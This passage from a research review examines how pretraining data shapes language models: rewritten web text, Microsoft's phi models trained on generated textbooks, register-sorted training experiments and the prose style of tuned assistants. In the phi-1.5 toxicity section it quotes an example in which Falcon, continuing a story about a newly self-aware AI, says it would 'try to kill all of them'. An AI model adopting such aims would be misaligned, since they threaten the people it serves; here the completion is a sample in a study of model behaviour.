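| High-scoring | List of facts | 203.2 |
| High-scoring | Condensed version | 157.6 |

The two Wikipedia-style sets total 709 billion tokens, roughly 190 times the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available to the Olmo 3 team. Wikipedia-style rewriting can therefore give encyclopedic prose far more weight in pretraining than repeating Wikipedia itself any reasonable number of times.

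Su and colleagues tested the rewrites by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. Rewriting the low-scoring pages raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suspect that the rewriter introduced misinformation but did not check its output for accuracy or fidelity. In a mixture that repeated high-scoring pages eight times, replacing four of the repetitions with rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

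### The original author's voice and judgements

Maini and colleagues measured how rewriting changed the reading level of C4 pages. The original pages were at about US grade 7 to 8, the Wikipedia-style versions at grade 10, and the question-and-answer versions at grade 6.

Their sample pages show less predictable changes in voice. In a recipe for turkey burgers, the writer loves tomatoes but leaves them off because they sometimes get in the way of other flavours, then invites readers to add them if they like. In the Wikipedia-style version, tomatoes "may overpower other flavors" and the choice is "up to the individual". The rewrite turns a personal preference into a general caution, makes the friendly invitation impersonal, and omits the writer's love of tomatoes. It also adds cooking times that are not in the original passage.

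Other judgements survive almost intact. In the rewrite of a fashion page, the claim that there is no denying the elegance of velvet becomes a claim that this elegance "cannot be denied", and the fashion writers' "we" remains. A rewritten car advertisement still invites readers to discover savings. These rewrites sound more formal, but they don't follow Wikipedia's policy of neutrality, and a model trained on them could learn to make a sales pitch in an encyclopedic tone.

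The choice of prompt probably has a large effect on what rewriting removes. The Nemotron-CC prompt for restating knowledge instructs the rewriter to disregard content without "useful facts or knowledge", so it could easily drop a writer's feelings about a law or a memory of a strike. The condensing prompt instructs it to keep examples and reasoning, so more of an argument should survive.

Rewriting may also add judgements that were not in the original pages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and in WRAP's main experiment the score rose from 34.1% with C4 alone to 44.0% with question-and-answer rewrites alone. Mixing the original pages back in reduced it to 40.6%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter had corrected misconceptions. *Recycling the Web* (2025) also reports a gain at 7 billion parameters, from 36.1% to 40.6%, after adding rewritten pages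 to filtered web text.

Correcting a false claim about vaccines is useful, but a rewriter that does this without being told to might also soften a harsh moral judgement or add a disclaimer. Some developers deliberately rewrite harmful pages to teach moral lessons. WRAP and Nemotron-CC were not designed to do this, and neither study measured whether the rewrites changed a model's moral or political positions.

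Developers can train a rewriter to stay closer to its source. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a rewriter rewarded only for quality drifted from the originals, and adding a reward for faithfulness reduced the drift. The checks included similarity of meaning and the share of names the rewrite kept. A rewrite that drops the tea reviewer's "I think" could still score well on both.

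## The phi models: training on textbook-style text

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft had a language model write new teaching material instead of rewriting existing pages. They trained small models, called phi, partly and later mostly on this material. The phi models led to an early direct claim that textbook-style training text changes how a base model behaves.

### "Textbook quality" in phi-1

Phi-1 is a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. In the phi-1 paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most public code is poor teaching material. Many files make no sense without other files, many only set constants or arrange buttons, and the useful algorithms are often buried in badly documented functions. The researchers guessed that a model would learn more from text that was, like a good textbook, "clear, self-contained, instructive,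 and balanced". These qualities concern usefulness to a learner, and the list doesn't mention formality, neutrality or politeness.

They put together three sets of training text.

| Set | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered code | About 6 billion | Public code that a classifier judged educational, after GPT-4 had rated about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner |
| Textbooks | Under 1 billion | GPT-3.5, which wrote explanations with code examples |
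| Exercises | About 180 million | GPT-3.5, which wrote about 880,000 short functions with descriptions |

A model given the same request many times tends to produce much the same text. The researchers therefore varied the topic and intended audience of the textbooks and constrained the function names in the exercises.

Phi-1 made about eight passes over the code and textbooks, then trained briefly on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a test of 164 problems in which a model completes a Python function from its description. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt.

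A smaller version with 350 million parameters shows how much each set contributed.

| Training text | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |

Despite the paper's title, the textbooks added only about 2 points, while the exercises added about 25. The exercises have the same format as the test, so the result resembles Maini and colleagues' finding that question-and-answer rewrites help more than Wikipedia-style ones.

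#### Were the exercises too close to the test?

With so many generated exercises, some could have been near-copies of HumanEval problems. Gunasekar and colleagues looked for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all false alarms. They then removed exercises whose code resembled a HumanEval solution and trained the model again. In the strictest version, they removed 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the total.

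| HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1 without similar exercises | StarCoder, better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a similar exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

The retrained model still beats StarCoder overall, which the researchers take as proof that contamination doesn't explain the result. But phi-1's entire lead comes from problems that resemble its exercises. On the other 48 problems, the three models' scores are within two problems of each other. Matching a model twelve times as large is still impressive, but less so than the overall score suggests.

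A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions with partial credit. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point gap hardly supports that. Partial credit rewards nearly correct answers, so it may have helped StarCoder more.

### Phi-1.5 and everyday knowledge

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method from code to ordinary prose. They generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on science, daily activities and theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people think and feel). They started from 20,000 topics and included samples of web text in the prompts for variety. Web pages therefore influenced the generated text, although phi-1.5 never trained on them directly.

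Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters, like phi-1, and was trained on 150 billion tokens. About six passes over the new text supplied 80% of those tokens, and phi-1's training data supplied the rest. The filtered code was the only human-written part of the training data.

To find out what web text would add, the researchers trained two more models of the same size. One used only filtered web text and code. The other used about 40% filtered web text, 40% generated text and 20% code.

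| Test | Web and code only | Phi-1.5 | Phi-1.5 with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

Educational filtering lowered scores on PIQA and HellaSwag in the FineWeb-Edu experiments. The generated text used for phi-1.5 raised PIQA scores and left HellaSwag scores about the same, probably because it covered daily life as well as school subjects. Adding web text made little difference except on code, and that gain is hard to interpret because the model with web text trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5.

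Microsoft did not release the generated textbooks. In 2024 Hugging Face tried to reproduce them with Cosmopedia, an open dataset of about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. Most prompts contained an extract from a web page and named an audience, such as young children, high-school students, college students or researchers. The dataset could therefore cover one topic in several registers, as an experiment on register would need. Early models lacked common sense, so the team added stories about everyday life. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia beat another small open model, TinyLlama, on several tests but did worse than phi-1.5.

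### Phi-1.5's toxicity tests

Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts designed to provoke toxic completions. They illustrate the problem with an unfinished sentence that calls some category of people inferior "because ...". A chat model can refuse to finish such a sentence, but a base model has to continue it somehow. They graded each response by hand as a pass, a fail or a failure to understand the prompt.

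| Model | Parameters | Pass | Fail | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 19 | 50 | 17 |

The paper reports only that Llama 2 and Falcon had fewer than 20 passes each, and subtraction gives 19. Phi-1.5's counts add up to 85, so one prompt is missing.

Phi-1.5 failed on 40% of the prompts, compared with 63% for Llama 2 and 58% for Falcon. It passed more prompts partly because it understood more of them. But among the prompts each model understood, phi-1.5 failed on 42%, Llama 2 on 74% and Falcon on 72%, so better comprehension doesn't explain its lower failure rate.

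A second test used 6,541 sentences about 13 demographic groups from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Its score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the toxic sentences than to the harmless ones. The paper charts the scores by group but bases its argument on the 86 prompts and one example. The score is also based on perplexity, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model would write.

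In the example prompt, an AI that has just become self-aware after years of taking orders describes the first thing it would do. In Falcon's completion, the AI would "try to kill all of them". In Llama 2's, it tried to work out what it was. In phi-1.5's, it wanted to "understand the motivations and intentions behind those directives". The rest of that completion contained an explanation of theory of mind, a story about a harmful order, and a final paragraph beginning "In conclusion".

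Li and colleagues see this as the model drawing on textbook material where other models draw on science fiction. That seems right, but the completion reflects the subjects of the generated training text as much as its style, because theory of mind was one of those subjects.

#### What else could explain the difference

The paper gives two explanations: the absence of web text in its abstract, and the textbook-like text in its discussion of the tests. Phi-1.5 combines two different interventions, removing abusive pages and adding textbooks.

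The version of phi-1.5 trained only on web text and code would have been a much better comparison than Llama 2 or Falcon, since it has the same size and design. The paper gives no results for it on the 86 prompts, so differences in model size, code training or web filtering could explain part of the gap.

The source of the textbooks is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues say they followed phi-1's method closely, and phi-1's textbooks came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained to avoid offensive answers. Phi-1.5 may have learned caution from the model that wrote its textbooks, regardless of their style, and forum posts written by the same model might have had a similar effect.

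The generated textbooks also include exercises with answers. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute phi-1.5's ability to follow simple instructions to these exercises. They make the training text resemble instruction-tuning data, so phi-1.5 was less of a pure base model than the models it was compared with. Its developers also wrote the prompts and graded the answers, apparently without hiding which model had produced them.

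The difference in failures is probably too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that replacing web text with generated textbooks can make a base model less toxic, but weak evidence that textbook style was the reason.

#### A moral at the end

The paper's other samples are better evidence of phi-1.5's default tone than the toxicity counts are. In one, the prompt describes a man who feels gloomy because it is raining in London in July. The model lists the sights he plans to visit, then closes with an unprompted lesson that weather is unpredictable and there is "always something to look forward to".

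Another sample has two complaints about a badly made video game, one meant to be polite and the other rude. The polite review calls the game "a terrible experience", and the rude one calls it "a waste of time and money". Both say the game's developers should have done better. If this pair is typical, phi-1.5 had trouble being rude on request, which would mean a narrower range of tone as well as a different default. A few samples picked by the model's developers can't establish that, but they suggest that its range of tone is worth measuring.

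### More web text in phi-3, less in phi-4

The next models were trained on far more text, and the share of generated text fell and then rose. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens in two phases. The first and longer phase used mostly web pages filtered by "educational level". The second combined the most strictly filtered of those pages with generated text meant to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills.

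The filter deliberately removed some facts. The report gives the example of a Premier League football result, which might be useful to a very large model but takes up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning. This differs from the usual reason for upweighting educational text, because the filter discards pages whose facts aren't worth remembering, even if they are accurate and well written.

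Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, shifted the balance back toward generated text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) found in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that another pass over generated text often helped more than new web pages. In one experiment, models trained for 12 passes over a fixed set of generated text did better on MMLU than models trained for four passes, with fresh web text making up the remaining tokens.

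They also trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web text. The table shows the change in score compared with the 14-billion-parameter version of phi-3.

| Training text | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half generated text, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

TriviaQA consists of quiz-style factual questions. Models trained without web text were better at reasoning but had less factual knowledge and made up more facts. Abdin and colleagues therefore kept some web text in the final mixture, although mixtures with more generated text had slightly higher average scores. The upweighting factors below are calculated from their figures.

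| Source | Unique tokens (billions) | Share of training | Epochs | Upweighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 290 | 40% | 13.8 | 4.5 |
| Rewritten web pages | 290 | 15% | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Filtered web pages | 1,300 | 15% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Code, partly generated | 820 | 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 580 | 10% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Phi-4's training mix upweighted generated text about as much as GPT-3's upweighted Wikipedia. It gave books and academic papers less weight than their share of the available text, so the model trained on far more generated teaching material than on real books and papers.

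The team still used human writing as a starting point, generating 50 kinds of dataset from passages and questions from books, websites and code. They found that small errors in a source passage could badly damage the text generated from it, and that questions written by people were much more effective than generated ones. Their web classifiers favoured pages full of scientific keywords, so they built a separate process to find good pages on arts, history, travel and entertainment.

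Abdin and colleagues addressed contamination better than Gunasekar and colleagues did. They tested phi-4 on American school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had collected all the training data, and it scored higher than some much larger models. This makes it unlikely that phi-4's high mathematics scores come from memorised questions, though it doesn't rule out contamination on other benchmarks.

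The newest phi model appears to be a 15-billion-parameter system from March 2026 that also takes images. It builds on Phi-4-reasoning, a version of phi-4 trained on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4-Reasoning Small Language Models to Rival OpenAI’s o3-Mini*. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) report in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* that they took most of the new training data from public datasets of images and text. They left the best examples nearly unchanged and used GPT-4o and o4-mini to replace wrong answers and poor captions. By then, generating models were used more to edit existing data than to write textbook-style text. Phi's role in Microsoft's products has also shrunk. In November 2026 the company replaced Phi-4-mini as the built-in model of its Edge browser with a smaller model called Aion Instruct,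 as Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*.

### Rare facts and untidy prompts

The phi models were consistently weaker on facts than on reasoning. The 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3 came close to GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.8% vs. 71.4%) but was far behind on TriviaQA (64.0% vs. 85.8%). Small models can store fewer facts whatever they train on, so the training mixture is only part of the reason. Mistral 7B, which is about twice the size of this phi-3 model, scored lower than it on MMLU (61.7%) but higher on TriviaQA (75.2%).

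Phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible but unknown name. It scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. The drop from phi-3 overstates the problem, because post-training had taught phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Abdin and colleagues consider this better behaviour despite the lower score.

Phi-1's other weakness was its sensitivity to the style of the prompt. Its performance dropped substantially when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, which Gunasekar and colleagues attribute to training text that varied too little in language and style. It also had trouble with longer prompts and with an ordinary word like "unchanged". A model trained on tidy text may do badly with the way people actually type, much as the FineWeb-Edu model fitted tweets poorly.

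Phi-4 had trouble keeping to a required format or style. It scored 63.0 on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, while Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 78.7. Its developers attribute this partly to their emphasis on questions and reasoning. They also report that phi-4 could give long, elaborate answers to simple questions because its training data contained so many worked solutions. Those solutions were in both pretraining and post-training, so this effect on the model's default style may not come from pretraining alone. Aneja and colleagues later guarded against a similar problem by using varied human prompts, since they expected overly polished ones to teach the model to answer only perfectly structured questions.

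### What a model inherits from its generator

A model trained on generated textbooks could pick up the generator's tone and values along with its facts. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged a debate about whether such training narrows later models, and replied that a model could plausibly outdo its teacher on a narrow task. Phi-4 outdid its teacher, GPT-4o, on a broader set of tasks. It scored 56.1 to GPT-4o's 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics.

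These replies are about ability, but a student model can become better than its teacher at algebra and still have picked up the teacher's manner. None of the phi reports measures whether that happened.

Phi-4 was meant to inherit some of its style from its training text. Abdin and colleagues point out that web forums sound very different from chats with a language model. If a fact appears only on forums, they argue, the model will assign it a low probability in a chat, so they had forum facts rewritten in a language model's style. This argument goes further than the simple odds calculation for registers, in which the mixture affects how a model writes but not which facts it can recall. The approach also meant that phi-4 was trained on text in an assistant's style throughout pretraining. Users can't easily tell how much this contributed to its final tone, because GPT-4o also supplied and judged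 many of the example answers in post-training, with style as one of the criteria.

Bias from the generator is harder to trace. Writing a textbook about taxation involves choosing which arguments to include and which to put first, and a chat model asked for thousands of them will probably make similar choices in most. Seeding with different topics and audiences varies the subject and difficulty without necessarily varying those choices. Nearly 14 passes over the same text would then reinforce them. The toxicity tests on phi-1.5 don't address this concern, because a textbook can favour one side without being toxic.

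Microsoft took the opposite approach with a later model, MAI-Thinking-1, which it reports pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text, with no synthetic data (Microsoft, 2026). According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company argues that a model trained on AI-generated text inherits traits from the model that produced the text. Bouchard notes in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, however, that later training did use the model's own outputs and synthetic environments. More than half of the pretraining data was code, so comparing the model with phi-4 would not isolate the effect of human prose on tone.

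## Models trained on one register at a time

The phi textbooks differed from web pages in author, subject and style, so it is hard to tell from them how much any one of these mattered. Myntti and colleagues instead sorted existing web pages by register, trained a separate model on each register, and then tried combinations. One register consists of wikis and information sites, so the study is a fairly direct test of what encyclopedic text contributes.

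### Sorting a corpus by register

The pages came from the English part of HPLT v2, a multilingual web corpus whose developers had already run an automatic register classifier on every document, giving each one several labels, one or none. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that informational description, the register that includes wikis, makes up 27.1% of the English documents. Narrative makes up 18.1%, opinion 5.4% and how-to text 1.8%, while 23.6% of documents have more than one label. The classifier's average F1 score was 77% on the five languages used to train it, so each register's set probably contains a fair amount of text from other registers.

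Myntti and colleagues chose a deduplicated but otherwise lightly cleaned version of the corpus, because cleaning rules might remove more of some registers than others. They trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each, copying the design of the FineWeb test models. Most registers had more text than that. Three had less, so their text was repeated, with five passes over lyrics, about three over speech, and 1.4 over pages that both instruct and inform.

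### Wikis lead on exam questions but not overall

The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for each single-register model and for two comparison models. The last column shows MMLU scores, which the paper gives only in a chart. The scores here are calculated from two averages printed in the paper, one that counts MMLU as a single test and one that counts each of its 57 subjects separately. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%.

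| Training text | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 46.6 | 30.9 |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Unsorted corpus | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7 | 29.8 |
| How-to | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1 | 27.4 |
| Informational description (wikis, information sites) | 43.7 | 31.7 |
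| Discussion forums | 43.1 | 27.7 |
| Speech | 42.2 | 28.5 |
| News only | 41.8 | 28.6 |
| Advertising | 39.3 | 25.8 |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4 | 26.6 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 | 25.8 |

The paper ranks opinion fourth among the single-register models, behind how-to text, but the final scores in its appendix are a tie.

The model trained on wikis and information sites had the best MMLU score in the study and the best score of any single-register model on the harder ARC science questions. Its average is lower because it was mediocre on most of the other tests. Its ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight exam knowledge gets. When the average counts every MMLU subject separately, this model comes first of the 19 in the study, with 33.4%, and the how-to model drops to fourth from last. Myntti and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the other average, because 57 of 65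 scores would otherwise come from one benchmark. But a developer who mainly wants a model to pass exams could reasonably take the same results as a reason to use more encyclopedic text.

No model trained on one of the nine main registers beat the model trained on the unsorted corpus, which suggests that variety matters more than picking the best kind of page. The exception is the hybrid class of pages that both instruct and inform, such as a bread recipe that explains what yeast does. On most tests the hybrid model scored between the how-to and informational models, but on three it beat both. Hybrid pages resemble a lesson more than an encyclopedia entry. It isn't clear whether combining instruction and information on one page helps more than including both kinds of page, because no model was trained on an equal mix of how-to and informational pages.

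The how-to model was near the top on PIQA (physical common sense) and HellaSwag (everyday scenes). The narrative model did well on WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and SIQA (social situations). The SIQA result is weak evidence, though, because even the models that improved most on that test gained only about 3 points over the whole of training.

#### Is it the register or the subject?

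Registers differ in subject as well as style, so a model trained on how-to pages may do well on PIQA because of the numbered steps or because of the cooking and plumbing. The rewriting experiments by Niklaus and colleagues help separate these explanations because they changed the form of pages but kept their content. Models trained with tutorials and other teaching formats had higher averages than those trained with DCLM's ordinary web pages, but did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests on which models trained on real how-to pages did best.

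Instructional form is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the how-to model does well on them. The subjects of its training text are a better explanation. Niklaus and colleagues mostly rewrote pages with high educational scores, and rewriting a page about the French Revolution as a tutorial doesn't teach a model practical tasks such as fixing a tap.

### Adding opinion to instructive and descriptive text

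In the second experiment, Myntti and colleagues started with a mixture of hybrid, how-to and descriptive pages, then added one register at a time. Every mixture had about 100 billion tokens, divided equally among its registers, so each addition reduced the number of tokens from the registers already there.

| Mixture | Share of each register | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, how-to and description | 33% | 46.6 | 29.8 |
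| With opinion added | 25% | 47.5 | 30.9 |
| With narrative added as well | 20% | 47.2 | 29.6 |
| With forum discussion added as well | 17% | 46.4 | 30.2 |
| With speech added as well | 14% | 46.5 | 30.3 |

Adding opinion to a mixture of instructive and descriptive text produced the best model in the study, 0.9 points ahead of the one trained on FineWeb. This result is the most relevant to encyclopedic upweighting, because reviews, opinion blogs and sermons are the opposite of what most developers want when they look for neutral, edited prose. Adding them even raised the MMLU score.

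Opinion makes up 5.4% of the corpus and 25% of the best mixture. That is about 4.6 times its original share, close to the boost Wikipedia got in GPT-3. The mixture boosts how-to text much more, to about 14 times its share of the corpus. These factors are rough because many documents with several labels also contain opinion or instructions.

The opinion model was strong on WinoGrande, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and adding opinion to the mixture greatly improved the mixture's CommonsenseQA score. A likely reason for the gain is that people who give opinions also give reasons, and much of what they discuss is ordinary life. For example, a reviewer who calls a tent useless will usually mention that it leaks. Encyclopedias seldom explain everyday judgments like this.

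#### How firm is the result?

Myntti and colleagues call the difference that opinion makes large, but it is 0.9 points from a single pair of training runs. Using different benchmarks, Niklaus and colleagues found that scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points depending on the random seed. If the register models vary about as much, the gain from opinion is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The paper also reports significant drops after forum discussion and speech were added. The score fell by 0.9 points when forum text was added, and barely changed when speech was added afterwards. Forum text may be harmful in itself, or it may be less useful than the text it replaced, as Myntti and colleagues acknowledge. They added the registers in only one order, so they can't separate the two explanations. A better test would add forum text instead of opinion to the first mixture, so that the two registers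 could be compared at the same share and alongside the same other registers.

Benchmark questions may also have leaked onto the web, and the classifier may have tended to put them in one register. If so, that register would look better than it is.

### Why news did badly

News did much worse than its parent register, narrative. Myntti and colleagues contrast this with *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), which took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a broad Norwegian corpus and continued its training on different kinds of publisher-owned text. Newspapers and books tended to improve the model's scores, while fiction seemed to lower them.

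The two results are compatible. A model trained only on news misses everyday knowledge, such as how to boil an egg, but a model trained on a wide range of text can still benefit from news. The sources also differ, because the Norwegian team had access to newspaper archives and paywalled articles, while Myntti and colleagues had only the news that a crawler could reach. A register's low score on its own is therefore poor evidence against including some of it in a training mix.

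### WebOrganizer and the formats that filters favour

Quality filters also change the mix of registers, though they aren't designed to. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into their 24 topics and 24 formats, to make such changes visible. They wrote the category definitions by hand, had a large Llama model label sample pages, and trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels. They found that topic and format were nearly independent, so a developer can change one without changing the other much. *Olmo 3* also uses WebOrganizer's topics.

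The "knowledge article" is the format closest to an encyclopedia entry. It has an objective, neutral style and comes from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or another reputable source. The table gives each format's share of the text before and after filtering. The last column gives the mixture that Wettig and colleagues predicted would be best for MMLU and HellaSwag together, based on 512 small models trained on random mixtures of formats.

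| Format | Web corpus | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| Essays and other long nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 20.3% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
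| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter more than quadruples the share of knowledge articles and removes nine-tenths of user reviews. Knowledge articles are the format most like an encyclopedia, and they get the largest boost even though encyclopedias don't appear in the filter's rating prompt. DCLM's filter keeps more comment sections and personal blogs, so the two filters probably produce models with quite different defaults.

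The predicted best mixture has fewer than half as many knowledge articles as FineWeb-Edu's filter selects, and about three times as many tutorials. It has almost no transcripts of speech. It gives high weight to instructions and little to news, which matches the findings of Myntti and colleagues. This agreement is reassuring because the two studies used different corpora, categories and methods.

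They seem to conflict on opinion, since the predicted mixture drops user reviews entirely. This may be because the useful part of the opinion register is its blogs and sermons. It may also be because the mixture was tuned on only two tests, neither of which is among those where opinion was strongest. Similarly, the mixture more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums but reduces that of comment sections, a difference that is hidden when both count as discussion.

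These shifts in format explain only part of the filters' benefit. Matching both topics and formats recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 35% of DCLM's, while matching formats alone recovered 33% and 16%. For FineWeb-Edu, matching topics alone recovered 29%, so matching both recovered more than the two separate gains combined. This could be chance, given the handful of runs, or particular pairings of topic and format could matter, such as knowledge articles about science.

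### What the benchmarks leave out

Myntti and colleagues did not measure whether their models picked up the tone or values of the training text. This matters most for opinion, the register with the most explicit value judgements. It includes sermons and makes up a quarter of the text in their best mixture. The models were also small and trained only on English.

Training on one register can raise scores on one test and lower them on another. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes nine models that were trained further on 30 million tokens of either formal or informal Québec French. Grammar scores barely changed. The informal text made eight of the nine models worse at understanding Québec expressions, but it made all nine better at understanding standard French ones.

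In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They concluded that fiction has a significant effect on how a model produces characters, meaning plausible people who don't exist. Fiction lowered benchmark scores in the Norwegian study, so a developer guided by those scores might remove text that teaches a model to write about people.

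*Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026) attempts this more directly. Wang and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on legal, literary, biomedical and other texts, with about 69 million tokens from each source, and gave the resulting 11 models a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. Models whose training text contained more imperatives scored as more extraverted. Wang and colleagues call this a causal link, but their sources also differ in subject, period and vocabulary, and 11 models are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The answers a model picks about itself may also have little to do with how it writes.

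## Writing style before and after instruction tuning

When researchers compare a model before and after post-training, the base version usually writes more like a person, and most of the familiar habits of chat assistants appear only in the tuned version. Pretraining data may still contribute, since assistants tend to write in an even, explanatory tone that resembles the textbooks and encyclopedias developers upweight. It may also determine which styles post-training can bring out.

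### Informational and involved writing

Biber's first dimension, which runs from involved to informational writing, is a common measure of this kind of difference. A text scores higher if it has many features of involved writing, such as second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs of thinking like "believe". It scores lower if it has many features of informational writing, such as nouns, longer words and adjectives in front of nouns.

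*A scale of conceptual orality and literacy* (2025) quotes two reasons Biber gave for why these features occur together. The first is purpose, since some people write to inform and others to interact. The second is the conditions of production. A writer who can edit chooses precise words, while a speaker under time pressure uses vaguer words and more fragmented sentences. A language model can't take back a token once it has produced it, as *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) points out. In this respect it is like a speaker, but its output looks like edited prose, presumably because it learned from finished text.

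On Biber's scale, which the University of Bamberg's *2.3 Dimensions of English* reproduces in a chart, telephone conversations score about 35, general fiction a little below 0, academic prose and news reports about −15, and official documents slightly lower. The chart doesn't include encyclopedias or web forums. *Characterising Online News Comments* measured both on a similar dimension but in different units, so its scores can't be compared with Biber's.

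| Kind of text | Score (higher is more involved) |
|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | 1.12 |
| Personal blog | 0.94 |
| Advice | 0.61 |
| Opinion blog | 0.05 |
| Frequently asked questions | −0.41 |
| News report | −0.54 |
| Encyclopedia article | −0.93 |
| Research article | −1.72 |

Encyclopedia articles and forum discussions are far apart, as expected. Advice and frequently asked questions fall on opposite sides of zero, although both are meant to help a reader with a problem. So an assistant's job doesn't determine where its writing should fall.

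### The grammar of tuned models

Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared human and model writing in a study published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They gave models the first 500 words of human texts, including television scripts and academic articles, and asked for another 500 words in the same style. They then counted 66 of Biber's features. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* gives these rates:

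| Feature | Models | Rate compared with human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participle clauses ("leaning on his agility") | Language models generally | 2 to 5 times |
| Nominalisations | Language models generally | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Passives that name no agent | GPT-4o | Half |
| "Camaraderie" and "tapestry" | Versions of ChatGPT | About 150 times |
| "Unease" | Versions of Llama | 60 to 100 times |

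A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, as when "ducks eat bread" becomes "the consumption of bread by ducks". Frequent nominalisations make prose dense and formal. The researchers concluded that models learn a noun-heavy, informational style that limits their ability to imitate other styles.

The low rate of passives doesn't fit the idea that the model simply imitates encyclopedias. Scholarly and technical prose often uses passives with no agent, such as "the bridge was completed in 1890", so a model that had only moved towards such prose should use more of them. Milička and colleagues also found that most models moved away from the abstract style that such passives help define. Assistants seem to resemble encyclopedias in their use of nouns but not in their use of passives.

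#### How close base models come

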